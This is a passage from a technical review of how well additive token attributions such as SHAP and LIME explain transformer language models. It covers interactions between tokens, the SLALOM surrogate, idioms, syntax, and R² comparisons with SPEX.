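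In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) give a similar proof and point out that it also covers rotary position embeddings, the standard choice in current models. Rotary embeddings use position only to compute the attention weights, so the weights on the copies may differ. But any weighted average of identical vectors is still that vector.

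*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows a related result for sequences of zeros and ones. If a transformer has no position embeddings and every token attends to all the others, its representations depend only on the ratio of zeros to ones. Doubling the whole sequence therefore leaves the representations unchanged, whereas it would double the sum of the weights in an additive model.

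### Start tokens and positions

BERT and GPT-2 add a different vector at each position, so ten copies of "perfect" are no longer identical and the proof doesn't apply. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it makes little difference in practice. They say that to recover a sum, the later parts of the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible input, and there are far more possible inputs than a network of BERT's size can memorise. This argument isn't convincing, because computing a sum doesn't require memorising inputs. When the attention weights are equal, the sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the network only needs that number to recover the sum.

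A special token at the start of the input is enough for a transformer to compute the input's length, because a head that gives all n tokens equal weight gives the start token a weight of 1/n. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer can recover absolute positions without position embeddings, and *StableMask* (2024) mentions adding a start token as a way to do this. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024), a layer can mark the beginning of any text whose first two tokens differ, even without a start token. Inputs that consist of a single repeated token are therefore a special case.

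With a start token, a single attention head can come very close to an additive model. Suppose the start token has 10,000 times the attention weight of any word and a value of 0, while each word's value is 10,000 times its weight in the additive model. For a text of n words, the head's weighted average is then the additive sum multiplied by 10,000/(10,000 + n). At 30 words, the average is within 0.3% of the sum. The architecture allows such a head, though training might never produce one.

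Language models do keep track of repetition in ordinary prompts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appeared in a list, and trained linear probes to predict the count from the models' internal vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onwards, although the model answered "8" for a list of ten. A layer near the end overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. Each extra "apple" also lengthens the prompt, so the probes may have relied on its length instead of the number of apples, but the proof requires a model that encodes neither.

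### Masking at a fixed length

The proof compares inputs of different lengths, whereas many explanations keep the length fixed by replacing absent tokens with a neutral one. Take a prompt of n tokens and a head that gives every position equal weight. If token i contributes uᵢ when present and a mask contributes m, the head's output for a set S of tokens is

m + Σ (uᵢ − m)/n, summed over the tokens i in S

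This model is additive because each token adds (uᵢ − m)/n regardless of which other tokens are present. An average over a fixed number of positions is a sum divided by a constant.

When the attention weights are unequal, interactions reappear. Suppose that "good" contributes 2, "terrible" contributes −2 and a mask contributes 0, and that "terrible" has nine times the weight of either of the others. Replacing a mask with "good" then raises the output from 0 to 1 if the other token is a mask, but only from −1.8 to −1.6 if the other token is "terrible". How additive a transformer is on a masked prompt therefore depends on how much its attention weights shift as words are masked, and on how the rest of the network processes the averages.

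*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a text classifier with a single attention layer and position embeddings. It analyzes explanations from LIME, a method that fits a linear function to the model's outputs on randomly masked versions of a text. The paper proves that LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately proportional to the word's attention weight times its contribution, minus the same product for the mask. For this simple model, the additive fit therefore recovers a quantity that the model computes.

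Their theorem assumes a long text of distinct words that fills only a small part of a fixed input window. Masking a word hardly changes the total that the softmax divides by, so the model stays close to additive. Lopardo and colleagues found that the formula also worked well for texts of a few dozen words, some of them repeated. They warn that approximation errors could accumulate over several layers, so the result may not carry over to full-sized models.

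### Transformers trained on an additive rule

A transformer's architecture limits the functions it can compute, and training determines which of them it learns. Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on artificial texts labelled by an additive rule. Each text is a random series of words from a vocabulary of ten, with 15 words on average and at most 30. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" have a weight of 0. "Good", "best" and "perfect" have weights of 0.6, 1 and 1.5, and "ok", "bad" and "worst" have weights of −0.6, −1 and −1.5. The sum of the weights is the log odds that the text gets a positive label.

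They then gave the trained models inputs that only repeated the word "perfect". Small fully connected networks followed the rule well, and their outputs kept rising with the number of repetitions. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave nearly constant outputs, and extra layers didn't help. All three had position embeddings, and the BERT models also had a start token, so the proof alone doesn't explain this result. The transformers seem to have learned something close to an average, even though their architecture allowed them to do better.

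The test inputs were also very different from the training texts, where only one word in twenty is "perfect". At that rate, the chance that a ten-word text consists entirely of "perfect" is about one in ten trillion. The experiment shows how transformers extend a rule to extreme inputs, not how they treat masked versions of a normal text.

The outputs of a BERT model with four layers give a closer look.

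| Input | Output (log odds) |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

No additive model fits these outputs. Since "perfect" in second position adds nothing after "perfect", in an additive model it would also add nothing after "worst", and "worst perfect" would stay at −2.6. An average with equal weights predicts −0.05, which is almost exactly the actual output.

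The same model can still be nearly additive within a single prompt. Suppose it outputs 0 when both words are absent. For "worst perfect", the interaction is then 0 + 2.6 − 2.5 + 0 = 0.1, close to zero. For "perfect perfect", it is 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.5, as in the OR game. So even when no single additive rule fits a model across all inputs, token scores may describe a particular input well or badly.

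Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP scores for the repeated word. Under the rule that generated the data, each "perfect" should score 1.5 at any length. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short inputs and too low in long ones. This follows from efficiency, because n copies split an output that doesn't grow with n, so their average score falls in proportion to 1/n. The transformers hadn't learned the rule, and the scores correctly divided the output they did produce. The researchers, however, present the result as a failure of SHAP to recover the rule.

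A further test used 10,000 new texts like those in the training data. The researchers fitted several surrogates to the transformers' outputs, including a linear one with a single weight per word. Across the three architectures and four depths, the linear surrogate had a mean squared error of between 0.20 and 0.51. The true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate leaves less than a tenth of the variation unexplained, so the models may be far closer to additive on typical texts than on repetitions of "perfect". A surrogate whose weights also depend on position did worse in every case. It includes the linear surrogate as a special case, so the likely reason is the penalty used in fitting its 300 coefficients.

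### SLALOM: a value and an importance for each token

The surrogate with the lowest errors in that test, between 0.07 and 0.28, was the researchers' own proposal. They call it SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It imitates a single attention head and gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ · value(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(importance(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(importance(tⱼ))

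A token's value is the output when the token appears alone. Its importance determines how much weight it gets when other tokens are present. Only differences in importance matter, so the method fixes the sum of the importances.

Suppose that "good" alone gives an output of 2, "terrible" alone gives −2, and both together give −1.6. The tokens' values are then 2 and −2, and the joint output is their weighted average, with a weight of 0.1 on "good" and 0.9 on "terrible". Since the second weight is nine times the first, the importance of "terrible" is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If a model follows SLALOM exactly, 2V − 1 outputs are enough to find the value and importance of every token in a vocabulary of V tokens. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM function, including the nearly additive one with the heavy start token.

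The two numbers also determine the deletion effect. Removing token i changes the output by

αᵢ · (F − value(tᵢ)) / (1 − αᵢ)

Deleting a word therefore lowers the output only if the word's value is above the current output. In a review with an output of 2, removing a mildly positive word with a value of 1 raises the output, because the word was pulling the average down. An additive score can't represent this dependence on the rest of the review.

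SLALOM's output is a weighted average of token values, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. It therefore can't represent "not good" when the words have outputs of 0 and 2 alone but −2 together. SLALOM also ignores word order, and Leemann and colleagues note that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases and clauses. It accounts for the interactions that come from sharing attention, but not for negation or idioms.

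To check that the method can recover a known rule, they generated a second dataset from a SLALOM function with 200 words, trained transformers on it, and fitted SLALOM to the results. The recovered function matched the original log odds with a mean squared error of at most 0.0002. This suggests that transformers learn averages more easily than sums, but the comparison is uneven because these transformers were trained on 400,000 texts and those for the additive rule on 25,000.

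On real film reviews, a word's value and its importance describe different things. "The" had a positive value but a very low importance, so it leaned positive on its own but had little effect in a sentence. Values correlated fairly well (0.64 on average) with a simple measure of how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, but importances correlated with it only weakly (0.34).

In one case study, SLALOM rated harmless words such as "anyway", "somehow" and "probably" as both important and negative. Four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, made a BERT classifier label it negative.

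### Predicting outputs and ranking tokens

Leemann and colleagues tested how well explanations predict changes in the output and how well they rank tokens. To test prediction, they removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and compared the change in output with the change each explanation implied. For SHAP and other additive scores, the implied drop is the sum of the removed tokens' scores, so the test measures the error readers make when they treat scores as the effects of deleting tokens. SLALOM-fidel, the version of SLALOM designed for accuracy, had an error up to 70% lower than the next best method, the layer-tracing AttnLRP (LRP in the table below). The additive methods all had similar errors.

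Part of this advantage may come from the inputs used for fitting. SLALOM-fidel is fitted to versions of the review with up to five tokens removed, which closely resemble the test inputs. SHAP's scores also have to account for nearly empty versions and satisfy efficiency. Fitting an additive function to the same shortened reviews would show how much of the gain comes from SLALOM's formula.

The researchers used two standard tests of ranking. The deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how far the prediction falls. The insertion test adds tokens in the same order and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so the researchers combined SLALOM's two numbers by multiplying each token's value by the exponential of its importance. The table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. SLALOM-eff is a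 faster version, fitted to random pairs of tokens from the review.

| Test | SLALOM-fidel | SLALOM-eff | SHAP | LRP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.094 |
| Film reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| Restaurant reviews, insertion (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
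| Restaurant reviews, deletion (higher is better) | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.663 |

SHAP tied with SLALOM-fidel on film reviews and did clearly better in the deletion test on restaurant reviews, so the method with the best predictions didn't produce the best ranking. Multiplying all of SHAP's scores by ten would ruin its predictions without changing its ranking. A method can also accurately predict the effect of removing ten random words from a long review without identifying the few words that matter most, because most of the ten are unimportant.

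SLALOM's ranking may also be inaccurate because of a shortcut in its derivation. The effect of slightly reducing a token's presence is proportional to αᵢ · (value(tᵢ) − F), but the researchers dropped F from the formula. This can change the order of the tokens, because the omitted term, αᵢ · F, differs between them. The mildly positive word in the very positive review gets a positive score, even though removing it would raise the output.

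These results give good reason to use SHAP to find the most influential words in a review, despite its poorer predictions. But estimating how far the output would fall without a given word requires a method that predicts well, or a direct test.

### Rules from formal languages

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used artificial data to test interaction scores instead of token scores. They trained small networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones in three formal languages. In the first, the first two symbols of a valid string are identical and the rest are random. The second consists of correctly nested brackets of two types. The third consists of palindromes, in which each symbol in the first half has a partner in the second. They kept only networks that classified every training and test string correctly.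 The published results are for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

The first language shows why token scores can't reveal such a rule. Suppose a network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for others, and an analyst fills the gaps with symbols from randomly chosen valid strings. The language has three symbols, and the input starts with "aa". Replacing both symbols gives another matching pair, so the output is still 1. Replacing only one gives a match a third of the time, so the average output is ⅓. Restoring either symbol therefore lowers the output by ⅔ if it is restored first and raises it by ⅔ if it is restored second, so each symbol's Shapley value is 0. The interaction between the two symbols, which captures the entire rule, is 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 1 = 4/3.

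Jumelet and Zuidema checked whether each method gave the strongest interactions to the pairs linked by the rule, such as an opening bracket and its partner. They scored each method so that 1 is perfect and random interactions would get about 0.5. The results depended heavily on how they replaced missing symbols, as the table shows for the Shapley interaction index. They didn't report results for the last two replacement options on the first language.

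| Replacement for missing symbols | Identical first two | Nested brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Symbols from random valid strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fixed swap that keeps the string valid | – | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Symbols chosen to fit those still present | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Shapley-Taylor index behaved much the same way. Other methods were less reliable. Archipelago, which detects groups of interacting symbols and then scores each group, identified the rule of the first language perfectly when replacements came from corrupted strings, but scored 0.24, well below chance, when they came from valid strings. On the brackets, it never scored above 0.56.

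Researchers who know the rule can tell when an explanation is wrong. If a network has perfect accuracy on nested brackets and a method finds no link between the matching ones, the method has missed a link that the network must be using. With real reviews, the same result might mean that the method failed or that the model ignores the link. But perfect accuracy on complete strings doesn't guarantee that a network follows the rule on strings with gaps. The poor results for the vector of zeros may partly reflect how the networks react to an input that never occurs in training, rather than a fault in the index.

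Researchers also need to check that the model has learned the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema did so by requiring perfect accuracy. In the experiment with the additive rule, the transformers had not learned to add up repetitions of "perfect", so their scores could not be expected to match the weights used to generate the data.

Success on a small language doesn't show which method to trust on a large model. Jumelet and Zuidema repeated their comparison on RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and used the links between words in a syntactic analysis as the expected interactions. With both the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, the best replacement they tried was now the vector of zeros, which had done worst on all three formal languages. They call this the attribution generalisation problem. Since nobody knows which rules RoBERTa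 follows, the change could mean that the results from small networks don't apply to large ones, or that RoBERTa relies less on syntactic links than they assumed.

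## Interactions and linguistic structure in language models

Ordinary text has no known rule to check an explanation against, but linguists know a good deal about which words depend on one another. If interactions in a language model follow that structure, readers can predict where token scores are likely to mislead them. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, tested this on GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the text before it, and BERT, which fills in a hidden token from the text on both sides. They took English text from Wikipedia, cut each input to 20 tokens, and compared the interactions between pairs of tokens with the tokens' distance from each other, grammatical relation and membership in idioms.

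### Measuring interactions around the intact text

For two tokens a and b, the measure combines four outputs: one for the intact text N, one without a, one without b, and one without either. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The interaction is

‖v(N) − v(N without a) − v(N without b) + v(N without both)‖ / ‖v(N)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares). The table applies the formula to an invented model that chooses between two possible next words. It shows the probability of one of them.

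| Relation between a and b | Intact text | Without a | Without b | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own effect | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Either is enough, and so is a third token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The measure can't distinguish tokens that need each other from tokens that duplicate each other, because a length has no sign. It also misses redundancy among three or more tokens. In the last row, each of the three tokens would have a Shapley value of 0.13 and a deletion effect of 0, yet the measured interaction is 0.

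The full Shapley-Taylor index, which gives the measure its name, would detect this redundancy because it averages over all contexts, including those without the third token. In a 20-token text, the intact context has only about 0.5% of the weight in that index, but it is the only context the paper's formula uses. The paper also describes sampling contexts at random, so it is unclear what the published numbers average over.

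### Distance

In both GPT-2 and BERT, interaction falls steadily with the distance between the two tokens and with the pair's distance from the word that the model predicts. As the distance grows from one token to six, the average falls from roughly 0.6 to 0.5 in GPT-2, and from a little under 0.3 to a little over 0.2 in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat more distant context as a bag of words, in which each word contributes separately.

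The trend is clear, but this conclusion overstates it. At six tokens, the interaction in GPT-2 is still about half as large as the output. Texts of 20 tokens are also too short to show how a model treats a word several paragraphs back.

Interactions may shrink with distance because distant words have less effect on the prediction. Suppose a nearby word changes a probability by 0.40 and has an interaction of 0.10 with its neighbour, while a distant word changes it by 0.02 and has an interaction of 0.01. The distant interaction is ten times smaller, but it is half of that word's effect, whereas the nearby interaction is a quarter. A reader who treats a token's score as the effect of deleting it will therefore probably make a smaller absolute error for distant words, but the study doesn't test whether the error is also smaller relative to the score.

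Measuring interactions between pairs of tokens may also miss interactions among larger groups. According to *L²M* (2025), the statistical dependence between two tokens in natural language fades with distance, but the dependence between two long blocks of text grows with their length. This finding is about text rather than model outputs, but a model that exploits such dependence has to draw on many distant tokens at once, and small pairwise interactions don't guarantee that the effects of those tokens are additive.

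### Syntax

Words can be close in a sentence without being closely related in its grammar. In "the old house near the river collapsed", "river" is next to "collapsed", but the verb's subject is "house", four words earlier. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on, and syntactic distance counts the links between two words. This distance is one for "house" and "collapsed" and three for "river" and "collapsed".

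Singhvi and colleagues compared token pairs at the same positional distances to test whether grammatically closer tokens interact more, which would produce a negative correlation between syntactic distance and interaction. They reported only the statistically significant correlations. In GPT-2, all 15 were negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. In BERT, five were negative and five positive, between −0.09 and 0.04.

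They call the relation in GPT-2 strong, but a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. The finding also changed between versions of the study. In the preprint, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), all significant correlations were negative in both models and stronger in BERT. The preprint used the same two models and Wikipedia corpus, but with 50-token inputs.

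Syntactic structure correlates with interactions between tokens, but too weakly for a reader to identify the tokens with unreliable scores from a parse of the sentence. A reader can still reasonably expect a modifier to interact with the word it modifies, as in "not good".

### Idioms and pieces of words

The results for idioms are more convincing. An automatic tagger marked multiword expressions in the texts and sorted them into two kinds. In strong expressions, such as "close call", the words take on a meaning they don't have elsewhere. In weak ones, such as "near miss", the words often occur together but keep their usual meanings. In both models, pairs within either kind of expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distance, and pairs in strong expressions interacted more than pairs in weak ones. Words in both kinds often occur together, so frequent co-occurrence can't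 fully explain the difference.

In the published version, this pattern holds across distances and is clearest when the model predicts a nearby word. In the preprint, it was consistent only in BERT, while in GPT-2 it appeared mainly when the tokens were farther from each other and from the predicted word.

Splitting an interaction equally between words works poorly for idioms. Tsai and colleagues give an example from a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Faith-Shap assigns 0.293 to the pair "blown" and "away", twice the 0.146 it assigns to "blown" alone. Each word's Shapley value includes only half of the pair's score, about 0.15, but deleting either word removes all of it.

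Tokenizers also split some words into pieces. An appendix to *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* reports that in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, pieces of the same word interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. This held in English, German and Turkish, though word pieces might be expected to behave like small idioms. The published version omits this experiment.

The preprint attributes the weak interaction between pieces of a word to the model's ability to guess a missing piece from the rest of the word, which means the piece adds little information. This can't be the whole explanation, because if either of two pieces is enough to recover the other, masking one changes nothing but masking both removes the word. That is a strong interaction, shown in the third row of the table above. The interaction can be weak only if the surrounding text also lets the model do without both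 pieces.

In the meta-attributions that Baniecki and colleagues computed for Gemma 3, the pairs that stood out in a prompt about a chest scan were "chest" and "ct", and the two word pieces that make up "classify". In a prompt about a vegan recipe, they were "is" and "vegan", and "honey" and "butter". The researchers also tested whether the method finds pairs that people had labelled as interacting, including negations, but they used a small sample of prompts with only two to four such pairs each.

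Masking itself may account for some of the measured interactions. The preprint replaced tokens with padding, which GPT-2 never saw in training. A replacement can also add meaning, as in the preprint's image example. Changing either of two pixels alone to a reference value turned a classifier's prediction from "skunk" to "mouse", while changing both turned it back to "skunk", probably because a single dark pixel left in the fur looked like an eye. Masking, rather than the animal's appearance, thus produced the same pattern as the parity game in a trained model.

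### Causal tests on idioms

Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that their models, from 2018 and 2019, are far smaller than those in commercial use. Two studies of newer models intervene directly in the computation, though those newer models are also small.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) used 245 idioms that also make sense literally. Each idiom appeared in an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations such as "old" or "sick" fit the figurative meaning, and "angry" or "mad" fit the literal one. For each idiom, the study added up the probabilities that Llama-3.2-1B assigned to 20 continuations of each kind.

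They then disabled one part of the model at a time by replacing its activity on the idiom's tokens with an average over all the idiom sentences. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. The same intervention had almost no effect from layer 4 onwards. Early layers played the same role in Llama-3.1-8B and in two Qwen2.5 models.

Oh and colleagues also copied activity from the important components into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container". On average, this raised the figurative total by 0.17 and lowered the literal total by 0.29. Copying from random components changed both by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

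Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found a similar sequence in Gemma 2 2B by changing one word at a time. "That was a piece of cake" means that something was easy, but "That was a slice of cake" doesn't. By layer 4, the model's internal vector for the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the vector for "That was easy" (1 means they point in the same direction), while the similarity for the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. Information passed between the idiom's tokens in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5.

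These experiments show that the model builds the figurative meaning from several tokens together, so no fixed contribution of "bucket" or "piece" could account for it. They don't measure Shapley interactions, because they change the model's internal activity or swap words instead of masking every subset of tokens.

They also suggest that the sign of an idiom's interaction depends on which continuation the analyst explains. "Kick" and "bucket" jointly make "sick" more likely and "angry" less likely than their literal meanings would. Oh and colleagues found that a literal pathway remains active alongside the figurative one, so an idiom need not behave like a pure AND.

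Idioms differ in how much their meaning depends on such combinations. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), models interpreted an idiom correctly more often when they treated its meaning as easier to infer from its parts. For Qwen2.5-32B, compositionality scores were 43% higher in English and 44% higher in Arabic for the idioms it got right than for those it got wrong. An idiom in a prompt is therefore a good reason to test for an interaction, but its presence alone doesn't show how large the interaction is.

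### Token scores from second derivatives

Masking-based interactions measure how removing one token alters the effect of removing another. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens, provides a similar measure for small changes to those vectors. Its entries for two different tokens show how a small change to one token's vector alters the effect of a small change to the other's.

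Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to score the tokens that lead a model to its next word. With their default settings, token i scores

Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention to the predicted position, adjusted for the size of the vectors that token passes on. Sᵢ measures the curvature of the predicted word's log-probability. Iᵢ measures how much masking token i changes the probabilities of all possible next words, so it is an unsigned deletion effect.

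Although HETA uses second derivatives, it gives only one number per token, and its curvature term, Sᵢ, leaves out most of the Hessian's information about interactions. The algorithm estimates Sᵢ only from second derivatives within token i's own vector. These derivatives are both zero for x₁·x₂, which is purely an interaction, and both 2 for x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction. Pramanik and colleagues derive a bound on the departure from additivity that depends on the Hessian entries for pairs of different tokens. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word makes the prediction more or less likely.

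Integrated Hessians, an older method, score pairs of inputs but mix interactions with individual effects. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with x₁ + x₁x₂², where x₂ has no effect unless x₁ is present. When both inputs are 1, the interaction is 1, and integrated Hessians assign 4/9 of it to x₂ alone. Baniecki and colleagues also note that second derivatives vanish in standard ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, even when their inputs interact strongly.

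Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table compares HETA with the best other method in each test. Higher scores are better in every test.

| Test | Model | HETA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the scores guide the perturbation | GPT-J 6B | 10.3 | 2.05 |
| The same test | Llama-3.1 70B | 9.9 | 1.55 |
| Weight on the relevant passage | Llama-3.1 70B | 5.10 | 3.78 |
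| Deleting the highest-scoring tokens | GPT-J 6B | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Inserting the highest-scoring tokens | GPT-J 6B | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Every row except the third uses texts in which unrelated sentences separate two linked words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". HETA's lead is fivefold or more on the perturbation test but almost disappears on the standard deletion and insertion tests.

For the third row, the researchers built 2,000 inputs, each joining an irrelevant story to a science passage that answers a question. The test subtracts the story's share of the total score from the relevant tokens' share. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so the published values don't fit the stated definition. They may still rank the methods correctly, but their size has no clear meaning.

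Removing parts of HETA shows how much its second derivatives contribute. Averaged over the four models, the full method located the words that support an answer with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would be perfect). The score fell to 0.72 without the curvature term, which uses the second derivatives, to 0.69 without the masking term and to 0.64 without the attention term, so curvature helps, but less than either of the other two. The comparisons don't include Shapley values, so they can't show whether HETA describes interacting tokens any better than an additive explanation does.

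## How well additive scores reproduce a language model's outputs

To measure how much of a model's behaviour an additive explanation misses in total, which interactions between pairs of words don't show, researchers mask a prompt at random many times. Each time, they add up the scores of the remaining tokens and compare the sum with the model's output for that masked prompt. They usually summarise the comparison as R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the scores reproduce.

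### R² for "not good"

For a surrogate g, such as a constant plus the scores of the tokens present,

R² = 1 − Σ [v(S) − g(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]², with both sums over the masked inputs S

Here v̄ is the average of the model's outputs. R² is 1 if g matches every output, 0 if g does only as well as always predicting v̄, and negative if g does worse.

"Not good" has only four masked versions, and the model's outputs for them average 0.

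| Input | Model's output | Shapley scores | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 8 | 4 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.5 |

The squared distances of the model's outputs from their average sum to 8. The Shapley scores start from the output for the empty input, and their predictions are off by 2 for each single word. Their squared errors also sum to 8, so their R² is 0. The best additive fit can start from any value, and its predictions are off by 1 for every input.

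Both surrogates assign −2 to "not" and 0 to "good". They differ only in their starting point, and moving it from 0 to 1 raises R² from 0 to 0.5. No additive function can do better, because the other half of the variation comes from the interaction between the two tokens. In the Fourier form that SPEX uses, the coefficients are 1 for "not" and −1 for the pair, and each contributes its square, 1, to the variation.

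A low R² for Shapley scores can therefore come from interactions or from the requirement to match the model's outputs on the empty and full inputs exactly. The second cause can make R² negative. In parity, both tokens score 0, so the Shapley surrogate predicts 0 for every input and has an R² of −1. The best additive fit predicts ½ for every input and has an R² of 0.

In longer prompts, this requirement can worsen the fit much more. Suppose a review has 64 equally important words, with an output of 4 for the full text and 0 for the empty one. Each added word has less effect than the one before, and the output reaches 3 when half the words are present. Around that point, one more word adds about 1/16. Every word's Shapley value is 4/64, or 1/16, so the scores correctly predict the effect of adding or removing one word near the halfway point. But they predict an output of 2 for half the words,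 which is 1 too low. Over random masks, the outputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.25, so R² is about 1 − 1²/0.25² = −15. If the starting point were fitted instead of fixed at the empty text's output, R² would be close to 1.

### Results for SPEX

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX, their sparse search for interactions, with additive methods on three datasets. The first was 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, which a DistilBERT model classified as positive or negative. The other two were 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered both sets of questions. The players were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets.

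For the reviews, the output was the logit of the positive class. For the questions, it measured how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. The number of masks grew with input length, from about 16,000 to 43,000. Kang and colleagues then computed R² on 10,000 random test masks per input. The table shows the shortest and longest inputs from each dataset, and one group of reviews of intermediate length.

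| Input | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

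Banzhaf, LIME and SHAP scores are all additive. Of the three, Banzhaf scores are closest to the best additive fit, because they come from a regression that weights every random mask equally.

The shortest inputs give the clearest measure of interactions. Almost all of them have fewer subsets than masks, so the regression has little estimation error. The variation it misses, about 16% for short reviews and 62% for short HotpotQA contexts, must therefore come mainly from interactions. Adding a term for every pair of sentences raises R² for the short HotpotQA contexts from 0.38 to 0.63, adding triples raises it to 0.77, and adding groups of four raises it to 0.84. Such interactions could be expected in questions that require several facts at once.

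On the longest inputs, SPEX had a smaller lead over the additive methods, but it left 29% of the variation unexplained in the longest reviews and 45% in the longest DROP paragraphs. The missing part may consist of interactions too numerous or too small for SPEX to find, so the smaller lead doesn't prove that long prompts are nearly additive.

### SHAP and LASSO

SHAP has an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. Interactions can't explain this result, because Banzhaf scores are also additive and reach 0.59 on the same texts. Kang and colleagues find it unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to sum to the output for the full input, not to predict outputs for masked inputs.

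There are two other possible causes. The Shapley regression gives the most weight to inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete, whereas random masks of a long review almost all keep about half the words. Kang and colleagues also had to estimate the scores with KernelSHAP from a sample of masks, and the estimates may have been poor. Their results don't distinguish between these causes.

Adding interaction terms doesn't always help when the fit uses Shapley's weights. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap with a term for every pair of sentences had an R² of −19.14. Faith-Banzhaf, which has the same terms but weights all masks equally, reached 0.63. A very negative R² is therefore a reason not to use the scores to predict outputs for half-masked text, but it doesn't measure how strongly the tokens interact.

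A fairer test of additivity compares interactions with the best additive function available. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX against LASSO, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and left out SHAP because its R² had been below 0. They used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, and HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences. They again used DistilBERT for the reviews. For the questions, the main text lists two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX study. A fourth dataset paired images with captions.

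The number of masks was a multiple of n·log₂n, where n is the number of players. For a 256-word review, that meant 4,096 to 16,384 masks. On average across the datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15 to 25% better than the additive fit. Butler and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points of R².

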